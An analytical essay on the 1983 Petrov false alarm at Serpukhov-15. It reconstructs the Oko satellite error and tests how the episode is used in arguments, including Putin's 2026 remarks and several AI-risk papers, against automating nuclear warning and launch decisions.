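# The Petrov episode in arguments against automating nuclear warning and launch decisions

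## What happened on 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet military centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile. Within minutes it reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. The United States had launched no missiles. The episode has become a standard argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. According to this argument, a machine in Petrov's place would have accepted the report as true and escalated. Whether it would have done so depends on details that most retellings skip, starting with what the equipment did and what Petrov's job was.

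The alarm came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20, and the Pershings could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence agents abroad had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation called RYaN. NATO had also planned an exercise for that autumn, Able Archer 83, to rehearse the use of tactical nuclear weapons. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, by the arms-control analysts Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), Soviet leaders worried that the exercise was cover for a real invasion.

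### What an early-warning system is for

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to the leadership. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes its purpose as detecting the attack before the missiles arrive, so that the leaders can judge its size and origin, estimate the damage and choose a response.

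A land-based American missile needs 25 to 30 minutes to reach its target. Radars on Soviet territory cannot detect a warhead until it climbs above the horizon, which leaves perhaps 15 minutes of warning. Satellites can detect the missile's engines soon after launch, and Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union added them to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, is more sceptical in his later *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He holds that the satellites could provide an independent check on the radars but gave the leadership no extra time to decide, presumably because a cautious commander would wait for the radars anyway.

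Such a system can report an attack that is not happening, which is a false alarm, or fail to report one that is, which is a missed attack. The usual protection against false alarms is to require confirmation from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. For example, a radar can be used to check a satellite's warning, because sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared detector will not trigger one in a radar.

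The possible consequences of a false alarm depend on when a country plans to retaliate. Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing after the first warheads have exploded but before the attack is over. The Russian term for launch under attack, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, sometimes also covers launch on warning, so Russian statements are easy to misread. A country can also plan to absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The popular version of the Petrov story assumes that the Soviet Union practised launch on warning, which Podvig disputes.

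### How Oko worked

The satellite part of the Soviet system was called Oko, after an old Russian word for "eye". The first satellite flew in 1972, limited operations began in 1978, and the military accepted the system for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm.

Each satellite followed an elongated orbit. Podvig gives a low point of about 600 km above the Earth, a high point of about 39,700 km, and two circuits a day. (Forden and colleagues put the high point at about 32,000 km, but a twelve-hour orbit needs something close to the larger figure.) A satellite moves slowly near the high point of such an orbit, and every Oko satellite reached one of its two daily high points over northern Europe. From there it saw the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. Each satellite was in a good viewing position for about six hours a day, so several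 had to take turns. Podvig counts seven working in September 1983.

American satellites of the time looked down on the whole face of the Earth, but the grazing angle had two advantages, which Forden and colleagues explain. A missile that has climbed a little way shows up against the black of space, where there is almost nothing to confuse it with. Sunlight reflected off clouds or snow also has to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere before it reaches the satellite. The detectors probably worked at infrared wavelengths of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. At these wavelengths, the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust glow strongly, while the same gases in the cold air absorb most of the sunlight, so the missile appears bright against a dark Earth.

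The air that absorbs the sunlight also hides a missile until it rises above 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 km at the longer one. Oko therefore detected missiles roughly a minute after launch, in exchange for fewer false alarms. It could detect a missile only against space, not against the Earth's surface.

The satellites did little or no processing on board. They sent their images straight down to Serpukhov-15, a control centre near the village of Kurilovo, about 70 km southwest of Moscow, where computers searched the data for launches and produced an assessment automatically. Oko's designers were particularly proud that a computer, not a person, made the assessment. Each satellite also carried several smaller telescopes which, according to Podvig, most likely gave a wide view in infrared and visible light, and operators used that picture as an auxiliary channel.

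None of this equipment had a good record, so anyone who worked at Serpukhov-15 had reasons to distrust what the screens showed. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge meant to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and these destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before the designers removed the charges in 1983. The software also had problems.

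Petrov, an engineer by training, was in charge of the shift but controlled no weapons. His centre passed warnings to the command post of the early-warning army, two levels below the General Staff. The General Staff and the political leadership above it would decide whether to respond.

### The night, step by step

There is no public log of the night. The best reconstruction is Podvig's, which relies heavily on interviews Petrov gave to David Hoffman, a *Washington Post* reporter.

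The satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, which was nearing the high point of its orbit. Shortly after midnight the computer classified a signal from it as a missile launch, and a klaxon went off in the control room. Petrov told Hoffman that he and his crew spent the first 15 seconds in a state of shock, as quoted in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). A few minutes later the computer reported more launches, bringing the total to five, and the warning went up a category to "missile attack".

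By then the system had automatically sent the alarm to the command post of the early-warning army, and the alarm appears to have gone on from there through the whole chain to the General Staff. Petrov therefore could not have kept it from his superiors. They wanted to know what he made of it, and his later account suggests that they were telephoning him for more information.

The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the operators watching the satellite picture could not confirm a launch. Petrov also said later that the signal had passed through the system's thirty layers of verification too quickly to be believable. He reported to the army's command post that he judged the alarm to be false.

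The reasons he gave afterwards mixed evidence and hunch. The best known is the number of missiles. He had been taught that an American first strike would be massive, and he told Hoffman that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Shipler (2022), who quotes the remark, adds that the Soviet radars had detected nothing, and that Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and went with "a funny feeling in my gut". Podvig draws two more reasons from Petrov's account, that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year and that false alarms were known to happen in a system that was still new.

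The timing of Petrov's call is uncertain. The quotations from Hoffman's interview put the decision less than five minutes after the alert began. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) reproduces his remark to the Russian news agency TASS that he had called the command two minutes later. If he was counting from the last alarm, the accounts are consistent. If he was counting from the first, and the other four launches came "a few minutes" after it, he called before he knew there were five missiles, so he cannot yet have reasoned that five were too few to start a war. His first judgement may also have concerned a single missile, and he may have added the five-missile argument once the rest appeared. A single missile was an even less plausible start to a war, so the same reasoning would have applied, but the usual account probably combines two decisions into one.

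After that he could only wait. In a 2013 BBC interview, Petrov said that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened, and that he would already have known if the strike had been real. That roughly matches the flight time of a missile from Montana. He also said that he had never been sure the alarm was wrong.

### Sunlight on high cloud

After the false alarm, the military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. The commission reportedly found that Oko's software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. In his history of the system, Podvig also attributes the false alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections of the Sun.

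The familiar detail about clouds comes instead from Forden and colleagues, who inferred it from the satellite's position and call it a guess. It was dark in northern Europe, below Cosmos 1382, but still day in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had the main field of American land-based missiles. When the klaxon sounded, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom and out into space would have run into the Sun.

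Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that a cloud acted more like a mirror, reflecting light forward in one direction, many times brighter than usual. This is specular reflection, the effect that makes a low sun dazzling on water. If the clouds were also high, most of the air that would have absorbed the light lay below them, so the protection the designers had counted on was largely lost. The reflected light could then register on an infrared detector as the glow of a rocket engine. As different patches of cloud reflected the sunlight, the computer counted one launch after another.

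So for a few minutes, a viewing angle chosen to keep out reflected sunlight became close to the worst one possible. It is hard to say how surprised the designers should have been. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred since the system became operational the year before. September 1983 did bring the first autumn equinox after the military formally accepted Oko, but satellites had been flying in limited operation since 1978, and it would be a little odd if nobody had encountered the effect before.

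Some circumstantial evidence supports the reconstruction. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. This gave it a second, very different angle on the same missile fields, so that at any moment at least one of the two views would be free of glare. Forden and colleagues interpret this as a fix for the glare problem. They may be right, but the first of these satellites was launched in March 1984, only six months after the alarm, and was quite possibly already in preparation. The better attested part of the explanation, which is also the part that matters most here, is that natural light reached the sensor and the software identified it as missiles. The clouds over Malmstrom plausibly explain how the light got there.

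### Where the story comes from, and how far to trust it

Nobody outside the Soviet military heard of the incident for about a decade. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence and early-warning forces, made it public in 1993 in a Russian journal of military history. Many retellings wrongly date the disclosure to 1998. Hoffman's report in the *Washington Post* on 10 February 1999 brought the story to a Western audience. Hoffman interviewed Petrov again in 2006 and told the story at length in *The Dead Hand* (2009), his history of the end of the Cold War arms race. The BBC interview followed in 2013. By the time Petrov died in May 2017, he had received several international awards and played himself in the film *The Man Who Saved the World*.

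Few documents support this account. Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent, and historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. One of those histories, by N. G. Zavaliy, mentions what looks like the same alarm but dates it to July 1983, perhaps by mistake. Almost all the information about what happened inside the control room comes from Petrov himself.

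The accounts disagree about what Petrov did. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, and according to the article Forden wrote with Podvig and Postol, he "took no action". In this version, the world survived because one man held back a warning. In Podvig's later and more detailed account, the alert had already gone up automatically, and Petrov withheld only his confirmation, telephoning to report a false alarm. This account is stronger because it matches what Petrov told TASS, and even the earlier article left open the possibility that the warnings had gone to the General Staff without him.

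Accounts also differ on whether judging the alarm was Petrov's job. Forden and colleagues write that the centre at Serpukhov-15 was responsible for validating satellite warnings before passing them on. According to PIR Center, a Russian think tank on nuclear policy, the duty officer's job was to report the signal, and the main warning centre above him was responsible for analysing it and would compare it with data from other sensors. If so, Petrov went beyond his instructions by offering a judgement, though his superiors seem to have asked him for one.

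The same article is the most systematic attack on Petrov as a witness. It picks out three matters on which his interviews contradict one another:

- **The operators.** In some interviews Petrov said that he had been forbidden to use what the operators at the monitors told him. In others, their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide.
- **The red button.** Petrov described a button at the duty officer's post, under a metal cap with a lead seal, with no wires attached to it. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, says that Serpukhov-15 never had one.
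- **His discharge.** Petrov variously put the end of his career down to his wife's illness, to a log that he had not filled in on time, and to a commission in search of a scapegoat.

The article concludes that Petrov was embellishing. That is partly fair, since a man who tells a story for twenty years to reporters who want a hero will polish it. But much of the article's case rests on correspondence with Lata, who also says that the satellites were still in pilot operation and not yet connected to the command system. That is hard to reconcile with the system's formal acceptance in December 1982 and with an alarm that went up the chain of command automatically. The article also states, without a source, that the army discharged Petrov for revealing the events of that night without permission. But Petrov left the military in 1984, nine years before Votintsev made the matter public.

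The contradictions also differ in how much they matter to the argument about automation. The operators' role matters because, if their picture decided the question, Petrov was relying on a second source of data rather than his gut. Podvig's reconstruction places the visual check before Petrov's report. The red button and the reason Petrov's career ended do not affect the argument.

Podvig's view is also useful in judging whether to trust Petrov's account, because he thinks people have exaggerated the danger of that night and so has no interest in defending the popular story. He still sees no reason to doubt the account, and he notes that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have averted a nuclear war.

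## The argument that a machine would have escalated

Others have claimed on Petrov's behalf that he averted a nuclear war, and some now tell the story as a warning about artificial intelligence. The most prominent is Vladimir Putin, who told it on 1 October 2026 while speaking about the military use of AI at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum on international affairs.

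The Russian online newspaper Взгляд reports Putin's speech in *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году*, citing the president's website. Putin described the signal of five American missiles and said that "any algorithm" would have classified it as unambiguous grounds for an *otvetno-vstrechny udar* (launch on warning). But an experienced officer correctly suspected a fault in the system. "Had artificial intelligence been in his place, everything could have turned out quite differently," Putin said. He called the episode a very convincing example.

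The Russian term Putin used can mean either launch under attack or launch on warning. No warheads were on their way that night, so if the Soviet Union had waited for explosions before launching, it would not have launched. Putin's sentence therefore supports his warning only if he meant launch on warning.

Putin also preferred the officer because, as quoted in Lenta.ru's *Путин вспомнил о спасшем мир от ядерной войны советском офицере* (2026), people have a feel for things, intuition and a knack for unobvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones. He concluded that the limits on using AI in security are "a question of humanity's survival", a remark that leaves open where those limits should be and which tasks they should cover. He was not asking armies to give up the technology. According to Российская газета, in *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026),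 he said that nobody can stop technical progress but that people must understand its consequences, including the military ones. Russia uses AI in its weapons in Ukraine, and it inherited Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation even if an attack has destroyed the leadership.

Within hours, some of the Russian press had made the claim stronger. Putin is quoted as saying that things could have turned out differently. The military television channel Звезда, in *Путин вспомнил спасшего мир ракетчика Петрова в контексте угроз от ИИ* (2026), paraphrased him as fearing that the world might have faced full-scale nuclear war in 1983. The state news site Вести.ru had him declaring that no artificial intelligence could have found the error. This is a claim about what AI can do at any date, and it goes well beyond the sentences the site quotes. Many retellings of the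 Petrov story similarly put a modest claim close to a very bold one, which makes the evidence for the modest claim seem to support the bold one.

### The premises

Putin's version leaves several steps unstated. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The warning system reported an attack that was not there.
2. A machine in Petrov's seat would have confirmed the alarm.
3. A confirmed alarm would have led to a Soviet launch.
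4. Human officers will reliably doubt as Petrov did.
5. What held for the machines of 1983 holds for AI now.

Conclusion: people, not machines, should assess warnings and decide on launches.

Almost nobody disputes the premise that the alarm was false. The other four premises concern different things, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

The fact that a computer raised the alarm supports the claim that a machine would have confirmed it. But Petrov's job was to assess the computer's alarm. He had its output, the operators' failure to see anything in the satellite picture, and some general knowledge about how wars start. The computer's mistake shows how one program handled one stream of infrared data, and a program doing Petrov's job would have had a different task and possibly more information.

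Whether a confirmed alarm would have led to a launch depends on how the Soviet high command would have responded. If the generals and political leaders would have waited for radar to detect missiles, or for an explosion, a machine's confirmation would have frightened them for a quarter of an hour without causing a launch. Even proof that software would have failed in Petrov's place would therefore not show that a launch would have followed.

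The premise about human officers is a generalisation from one man's decision on one night. It also fits badly with the usual telling of the story, because the more remarkable Petrov's judgement was, the less reason there is to expect the same from other officers. A writer who presents him as a hero and also favours a general policy of trusting officers has to explain how both can be right.

The argument also depends on an analogy between the 1983 software and present-day systems. The software at Serpukhov-15 searched infrared data for launches. A modern neural network learns its classifications from examples, and a language model can take in written reports from several sources and produce a written assessment of them. These systems may well fail too, but anyone arguing by analogy has to show that they would fail for a similar reason.

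The conclusion also covers both assessing a warning and ordering a launch, but Petrov's job included at most the first. Accounts in which he declines to start a retaliatory strike, such as Взгляд's, are wrong on this point because he never had the power to start one.

The argument also rests on an unstated value judgement that launching on a false alarm is much worse than missing a real attack. An assessor who doubts alarms will sooner or later doubt a real one, and military planners who want automation worry about both mistakes. The judgement is reasonable for a country whose submarines and mobile missiles would survive a first strike, but a government that expected to lose its whole arsenal in the first half hour might not share it.

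### What would make the counterfactual true

"A machine would have escalated" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can check such a claim by observation, but it can still be true or false. On the usual account, which the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the situations where its "if" part holds and everything else stays as close as possible to what really happened. For example, whether "If she had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true depends on whether she was standing on a stone floor or a mattress.

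For the Petrov case, this means replacing only Petrov and keeping everything else about the night the same. The Sun, the satellite and the missile fields are still in line. The computer still reports five launches and the alert still goes up the chain automatically, while the operators see no missiles in their picture and worried superiors are on the telephone.

Whether a machine would have escalated depends on what kind of machine replaced Petrov. If the Soviet Union had abolished his post and sent the computer's alarms straight to his superiors, the alarm would certainly have gone up without anyone at Serpukhov-15 calling it false, although the officers above would still have had other sensors to compare it with. If Soviet engineers had written a second program to do Petrov's job, the result would have depended on the rules they chose. They might have trusted their satellites and written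 a program that passed on every alarm, or they might have made it wait for radar. If the replacement is a present-day AI system, the answer depends on its training, its instructions, and whether it receives the operators' report as well as the computer's.

The claim about "any algorithm" is false if taken literally. A programmer could write one line of code that labels every report of fewer than fifty missiles a false alarm. That program would have given the right answer on 26 September 1983, but it would also dismiss a real attack that opened with ten missiles. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a person or a program judges alarms well. The narrower claim worth testing is that the kind of machine a military would plausibly have built and installed would have confirmed the alarm.

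The claim that a machine *would* have escalated is much stronger than the claim that it *could* have. The first requires the machine to escalate in all the situations closest to the real one, while the second requires it in only one of them. Putin's remark about algorithms is a "would" claim, and needs a good deal of evidence about software. His remark about artificial intelligence in Petrov's place is a "could" claim, which hardly anyone would deny. But a tired or credulous officer could also have escalated, so the second remark gives no reason by itself to prefer people to machines.

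### A strong version and a weak one

The argument has a strong and a weak version, and much of the disagreement about the Petrov episode comes from confusing them. The strong version is that a machine in Petrov's place would have started a nuclear war. The weak version is only that removing a human check removes one chance to catch an error. The two versions require very different premises.

| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
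|---|---|---|
| The alarm was false | Needed | Needed |
| A machine would have confirmed it | Needed in full | Enough that it might have |
| A confirmed alarm would have led to a launch | Needed in full | Not needed, but it determines how much the check is worth |
| Officers reliably doubt | Not needed for the claim about 1983, but needed for the policy | Enough that some officers sometimes do |
| What held in 1983 holds now | Not needed for the claim about 1983, but needed for the policy | Enough that present software still makes errors that people can catch |

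The strong version of the argument requires much more than the weak one. Let *a* be the chance that the person or machine evaluating a false alarm confirms it, and let *b* be the chance that the leadership launches once it has a confirmed alarm. If the leaders never launch without a confirmation, the chance that a false alarm ends in war is *a* × *b*. The strong version requires both *a* and *b* to be close to 1 when a machine evaluates the alarm, while the weak version requires only that *a* be lower with a person there than without one.

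Suppose, hypothetically, that an officer confirms 40 per cent of false alarms, a machine confirms all of them, and the leadership launches on one confirmed false alarm in a hundred. A false alarm then leads to war 0.4 per cent of the time with the officer and 1 per cent of the time with the machine. The strong version is wrong in this case, because 99 times out of 100 the machine's mistake doesn't lead to war. But removing the officer makes an accidental war two and a half times as likely, which is an excellent reason to keep him. Showing that the Soviet leadership would probably not have launched in 1983 therefore refutes the strong version, but under the weak version it only reduces the amount of risk the machine adds.

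The weak version is easier to defend, but it proves less than people often want it to. It is an argument against *removing* a check, and engineers who propose automation usually propose to replace the check or add to it. If a better program confirmed only 10 per cent of false alarms, replacing the officer with it would cut the risk in the same example to 0.1 per cent. Keeping the officer and giving him the program as an adviser might be better still, or might be worse if he stops thinking for himself. The weak version alone is not enough to choose between these arrangements. The choice depends on the actual error rates, and there are few nuclear warning cases from which to estimate them.

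It also matters whether the checks fail together. A second program that reads the same satellite data with the same assumptions about sunlight will repeat the first program's mistake, so the two checks are little better than one. An officer is a useful second check to the extent that he draws on something else, such as the visible-light picture, the radars or an idea of what a first strike would look like. If he accepts whatever the screen shows, his *a* is 1 as well.

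### Kania's version, with another officer in the chair

An earlier use of the Petrov story, by Elsa Kania, starts from that last possibility. Kania is an analyst of Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published her article, *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare*, in 2017, and the Stanley Center reprinted it under the same title as Kania (2018), so the two citations are to a single statement of the case.

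Like Putin, she imagines someone else in Petrov's place, but she imagines another human officer. An officer "who simply trusted the early warning system" might have reported an American strike up the chain of command, and the outcome could have been thermonuclear war. Both she and Putin assume that confirming the alarm would have been dangerous. But she does not accept that officers in general would doubt the alarm as Petrov did, and she thinks the problem is likely to get worse.

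Her reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that as people get used to relying on algorithms in daily life, an officer in Petrov's position may be considerably less willing to question one. Keeping a human "in the loop", so that nothing happens without a person's approval, is therefore not enough if that person approves whatever appears on the screen.

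She supports this with accidents involving two military systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet over the Persian Gulf. She says the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system had identified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew trusted it too much to challenge the identification. In 2003 the US Army's highly automated Patriot air-defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents, which she attributes to naive trust and poorly prepared operators. People were present in all three cases and did not prevent the deaths. These were tactical engagements, in which crews had far less time than Petrov and could fire the weapons themselves, so they are weak evidence of how often an early-warning officer would go along with a false alarm. They do show that including a person in the chain does not guarantee that the person will exercise their own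 judgement.

Kania also notes that image-recognition systems built on deep neural networks can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the network misclassifies them. Sunlight caused Oko's error in 1983 by accident, but an enemy could deliberately fool a modern system or corrupt the data it learns from. In this respect, the comparison with 1983 may make present AI look safer than it is.

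She accordingly recommends safeguards rather than keeping machines out of the military. She thinks a ban on military AI unlikely, and she notes that some tasks, such as defending against a mass of incoming missiles, already move too fast for people. She recommends training and specialised careers for operators, so that they understand how their systems tend to fail, and several independent ways to check a system's picture of the world against reality. For operations too fast for direct control, she suggests automatic circuit breakers to stop an escalation.

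Putin's claim about algorithms and Kania's about ordinary officers can both be true. If they are, neither a machine nor the average lieutenant colonel would have called the alarm false, and a rule requiring a human on duty would have done little good on its own. The protection would have come from an officer who was ready to doubt the screen and had something to check it against.

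## Detecting, assessing and launching as separate tasks

An officer who doubts a warning on his screen can influence only his own part of the process. At least seven tasks lie between a satellite's sensor and a missile leaving its silo. People who say that a machine would have escalated in 1983 rarely specify which of these tasks the machine would have performed.

| Step | What it consists of | Soviet Union, 1983 |
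|---|---|---|
| Detecting a signal | A sensor registers something, such as a bright spot in infrared | Machine: the satellite's telescope |
| Classifying the signal | Software or a person labels it a missile launch | Machine: the computer at Serpukhov-15 |
| Sending the alarm upward | The label reaches the next command post | Machine, automatically, with officers also on the telephone |
| Assessing the threat | Somebody weighs the alarm against other evidence and judges whether an attack is really under way | People: Petrov, then the officers above him |
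| Advising the leader | The military command tells the leader what it thinks is happening and what the options are | People, with computer displays to help them |
| Authorising use | The leader permits the use of nuclear weapons | People: the political leadership with the General Staff |
| Transmitting the order | The order reaches the missiles and they launch | People and machines together |

Machines already did the first three tasks in 1983. Most writers who tell the story object to giving a machine Petrov's task or one of the later ones. An objection to any automation in early warning would also apply to Oko as it was then, even with Petrov on duty.

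### From signal to alarm

Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the Soviet military wanted Oko to give early warning of a massive attack. Such an attack would have to include land-based American missiles, so it mattered less that Oko's satellites could not see launches from submarines at sea. The system also could not deal with a small attack or a single launch. The military apparently accepted this because enough Soviet weapons would survive a small attack to retaliate. An alarm for five missiles was therefore odd, because the system was meant to detect a far larger attack. Petrov's reasoning about the number agreed with that purpose, though retellings often present it as instinct.

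The computer treated the same number as a reason to raise the alert from "launch" to "missile strike", in Petrov's words to the BBC, quoted in Paste's *Happy 35th Anniversary to the Closest the World Has Come* (2019). The software in effect compared five launches with one, while Petrov compared them with the massive strike he had been taught to expect. The software's rule makes sense if each detection is independent. But if Forden and his colleagues are right about the clouds, the five detections had a common cause, so the computer counted one mistake five times.

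The change of category also shows that classifying and assessing overlap. Calling a bright spot a launch is classification, but calling several launches an attack already involves some judgement about what they mean. This overlap helps to explain the designers' boast that computers did the assessment, which Podvig repeats on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project. In the table's terms, their computers did the classifying. The designers seem to have thought this left the crew little to assess, whereas Petrov treated the computer's label as one piece of evidence among several. Podvig adds that the episode led to a "stern conversation" between the minister of defence and the system's chief designer, so the ministry probably also thought classification was the step that had failed.

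The system sent the alarm and the computer's label up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could only confirm the alarm, call it false or say nothing. He had to give his own judgement by telephone. "There was no rule about how long we were allowed to think," he told the BBC. Podvig thinks it took courage to ring the command post and insist that the alarm was false, and he says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it or kept quiet.

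### From alarm to launch

The people above Petrov also relied on machines. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, from the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, a report of a detected event would go to the highest military officers' terminals, called Krokus. These showed the scale of the possible attack and where the warheads would probably land, and the military command used this information to judge whether the signal was credible.

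In a surprise attack, the satellites' "missile attack" signal would also activate Kazbek, a communications system with terminals in the offices of the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This would help move the command system from routine duty to combat mode. A computer's label could therefore activate the leaders' terminals before any person had agreed with it, though this describes the system in general and is not evidence that the terminals came on during Petrov's shift.

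Soviet procedure also had a stage before the authorisation to launch, in which the leadership could issue a preliminary command. This command readied the forces to carry out a later launch order but launched nothing by itself. Researchers at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, write that by reporting the warning to his superiors as a false alarm, Petrov de-escalated a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. This is a smaller claim than most made about Petrov, and it correctly describes him as assessing a warning.

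Launching also relies heavily on machines. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, give the example of communication rockets that beam launch codes to missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, which describes Russia after the Cold War, says that the General Staff could launch land-based missiles remotely, bypassing the launch crews. A crew that can refuse an order is also a human check, and remote launching removes it without any artificial intelligence.

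### Three published versions of the story

Writers on AI risk often use the episode to argue about launching, although Petrov's task was to assess a warning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, cites it as historical evidence that automated retaliation is dangerous. The paper has just described MonsterMind, an American programme for detecting and blocking cyberattacks, which might one day be able to strike back without human involvement. In its account of 1983, Soviet protocol required the military to treat such an alarm as a real attack and respond with a nuclear counterstrike. The paper says this would probably have happened if Petrov had passed the warning on, and that the false alarm could have triggered a nuclear war if an AI had been "in control".

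When launching is automated, the machine authorises the launch or runs the whole process. No machine had that power during the Petrov episode, and nobody came close to ordering a launch, so it is not a historical case of automated retaliation. It is still relevant to the dangers of automated retaliation, because a system that retaliates automatically depends on the alarms that trigger it. If someone had connected Oko's output directly to the missiles, its mistaking sunlight for missile launches could have started a nuclear war. That is a good argument against such a connection, but the evidence for it comes from an error in classification.

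Hendrycks and colleagues also describe Petrov as ignoring a warning that he could have passed on, although it had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig disputes that the protocol required a counterstrike. Hendrycks and colleagues do note that they simplified their style for a wide audience. Their introduction contains a better example of a human check on the use of a weapon. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. In this account, Arkhipov intervened in the decision to use the weapon, whereas Petrov only assessed a warning.

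Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, use the Petrov story to argue for human control in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They worry that competing militaries will replace human operators with faster and cheaper AI until no person can meaningfully oversee it. They write that Petrov declared a false alarm instead of "notifying leadership to launch a nuclear counteroffensive". This phrase combines the alarm, its assessment, the advice to the leader and the authorisation into one step, so an officer's report sounds like a request to launch.

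They go on to call his decision an act of disobedience, and ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit such disobedience. They suggest that perhaps nobody should build a system that is too risky to allow it. Oko did not control weapons, so the episode fits their worry about replacing operators much better. Petrov was an operator, and replacing him would have removed his judgement.

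He also probably did not disobey anyone. Even if judging the alarm was not strictly his job, no one has described an order that he refused. He used a telephone line that the computer did not control to report that its alarm was false. The practical question for designers of a modern warning system is whether an operator who disagrees with the software can still reach the people who decide.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, has an entry on the episode, *Incident 27*, that is harder to summarize because it combines several people's classifications. The entry opens with an allegation that the Soviet Union deployed an AI system "which harmed All Life on Earth", although the alarm harmed nobody. One set of ratings gives the system's autonomy as "low", meaning that it provided decision support and a human made the decision and acted on it. This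 is nearly right, but it leaves out the automatic forwarding of the alarm. Another set includes the remark "The system was not AI" and therefore records no AI harm.

Both descriptions can be defended, depending on the definition of AI. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "first wave" AI for programs that follow if-then rules written by people, and Oko's software probably qualifies. They note that such programs often perform poorly in novel situations because they can only follow their given rules, and the false alarm caused by reflected sunlight fits that description. Calling Oko AI or conventional software does not settle whether the episode supports keeping a human assessor, because a false alarm would be just as dangerous either way. Horowitz and colleagues discuss Petrov under automation in early warning, and treat systems that could launch a counterattack after the leadership's death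 as a separate application.

The news reports collected in the database disagree as well. One from the *Moscow Times* says that Petrov refused to order a launch. According to the Paste article, nuclear war could have followed within minutes if he had reported the computer's messages. But in Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018), Podvig says that the Soviet procedure was "to basically wait and see". The entry is good evidence that software produced a false alarm, but much weaker evidence about what a machine with authority to launch would have done, because Oko had no such authority.

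### When an assessment settles the decision

Those who cite Petrov against automation can reply that the steps are less separate in practice. A leader with a few minutes to decide cannot repeat the analysis. If a computer reports an attack with high confidence and the leader has no other information, the leader still has the authority to launch, but almost all the reasons for launching come from the computer. Automating the assessment can therefore shape the launch decision even when a person still makes it.

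In a history of the early-warning system, Podvig writes that countries planning to launch on warning have so little time that the procedures for assessing information and making decisions "have to be almost automatic". He adds that there may be no time to recognise a false alarm, let alone correct it. Horowitz and colleagues also warn of automation bias in people who keep formal control of a system.

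The earlier formula, in which *a* is the chance of confirmation and *b* the chance of a launch after it, shows how much the leader's situation matters. If a machine replaces an officer and *b* stays the same, the chance of war after a false alarm rises by:

(*a* for the machine − *a* for the officer) × *b*

With the invented figures used before (40 per cent for the officer, 100 for the machine), replacing the officer with the machine raises the chance of war by only 0.6 percentage points if the leadership launches on one confirmed false alarm in a hundred. If it launches on nine in ten, the increase is 54 points, and the assessor has nearly made the decision, whoever formally gives the order. If the leaders always wait for warheads to explode, *b* is zero for a false alarm, and the assessor can at most frighten them into readying their forces.

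In reality *b* might change. A leader might trust a computer more than a nervous lieutenant colonel, or might trust it less, particularly if it had been wrong before. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. The experiments did not involve heads of state facing a nuclear attack, so they can't be used to estimate *b*, but they are a reason not to assume that leaders will always defer to the machine.

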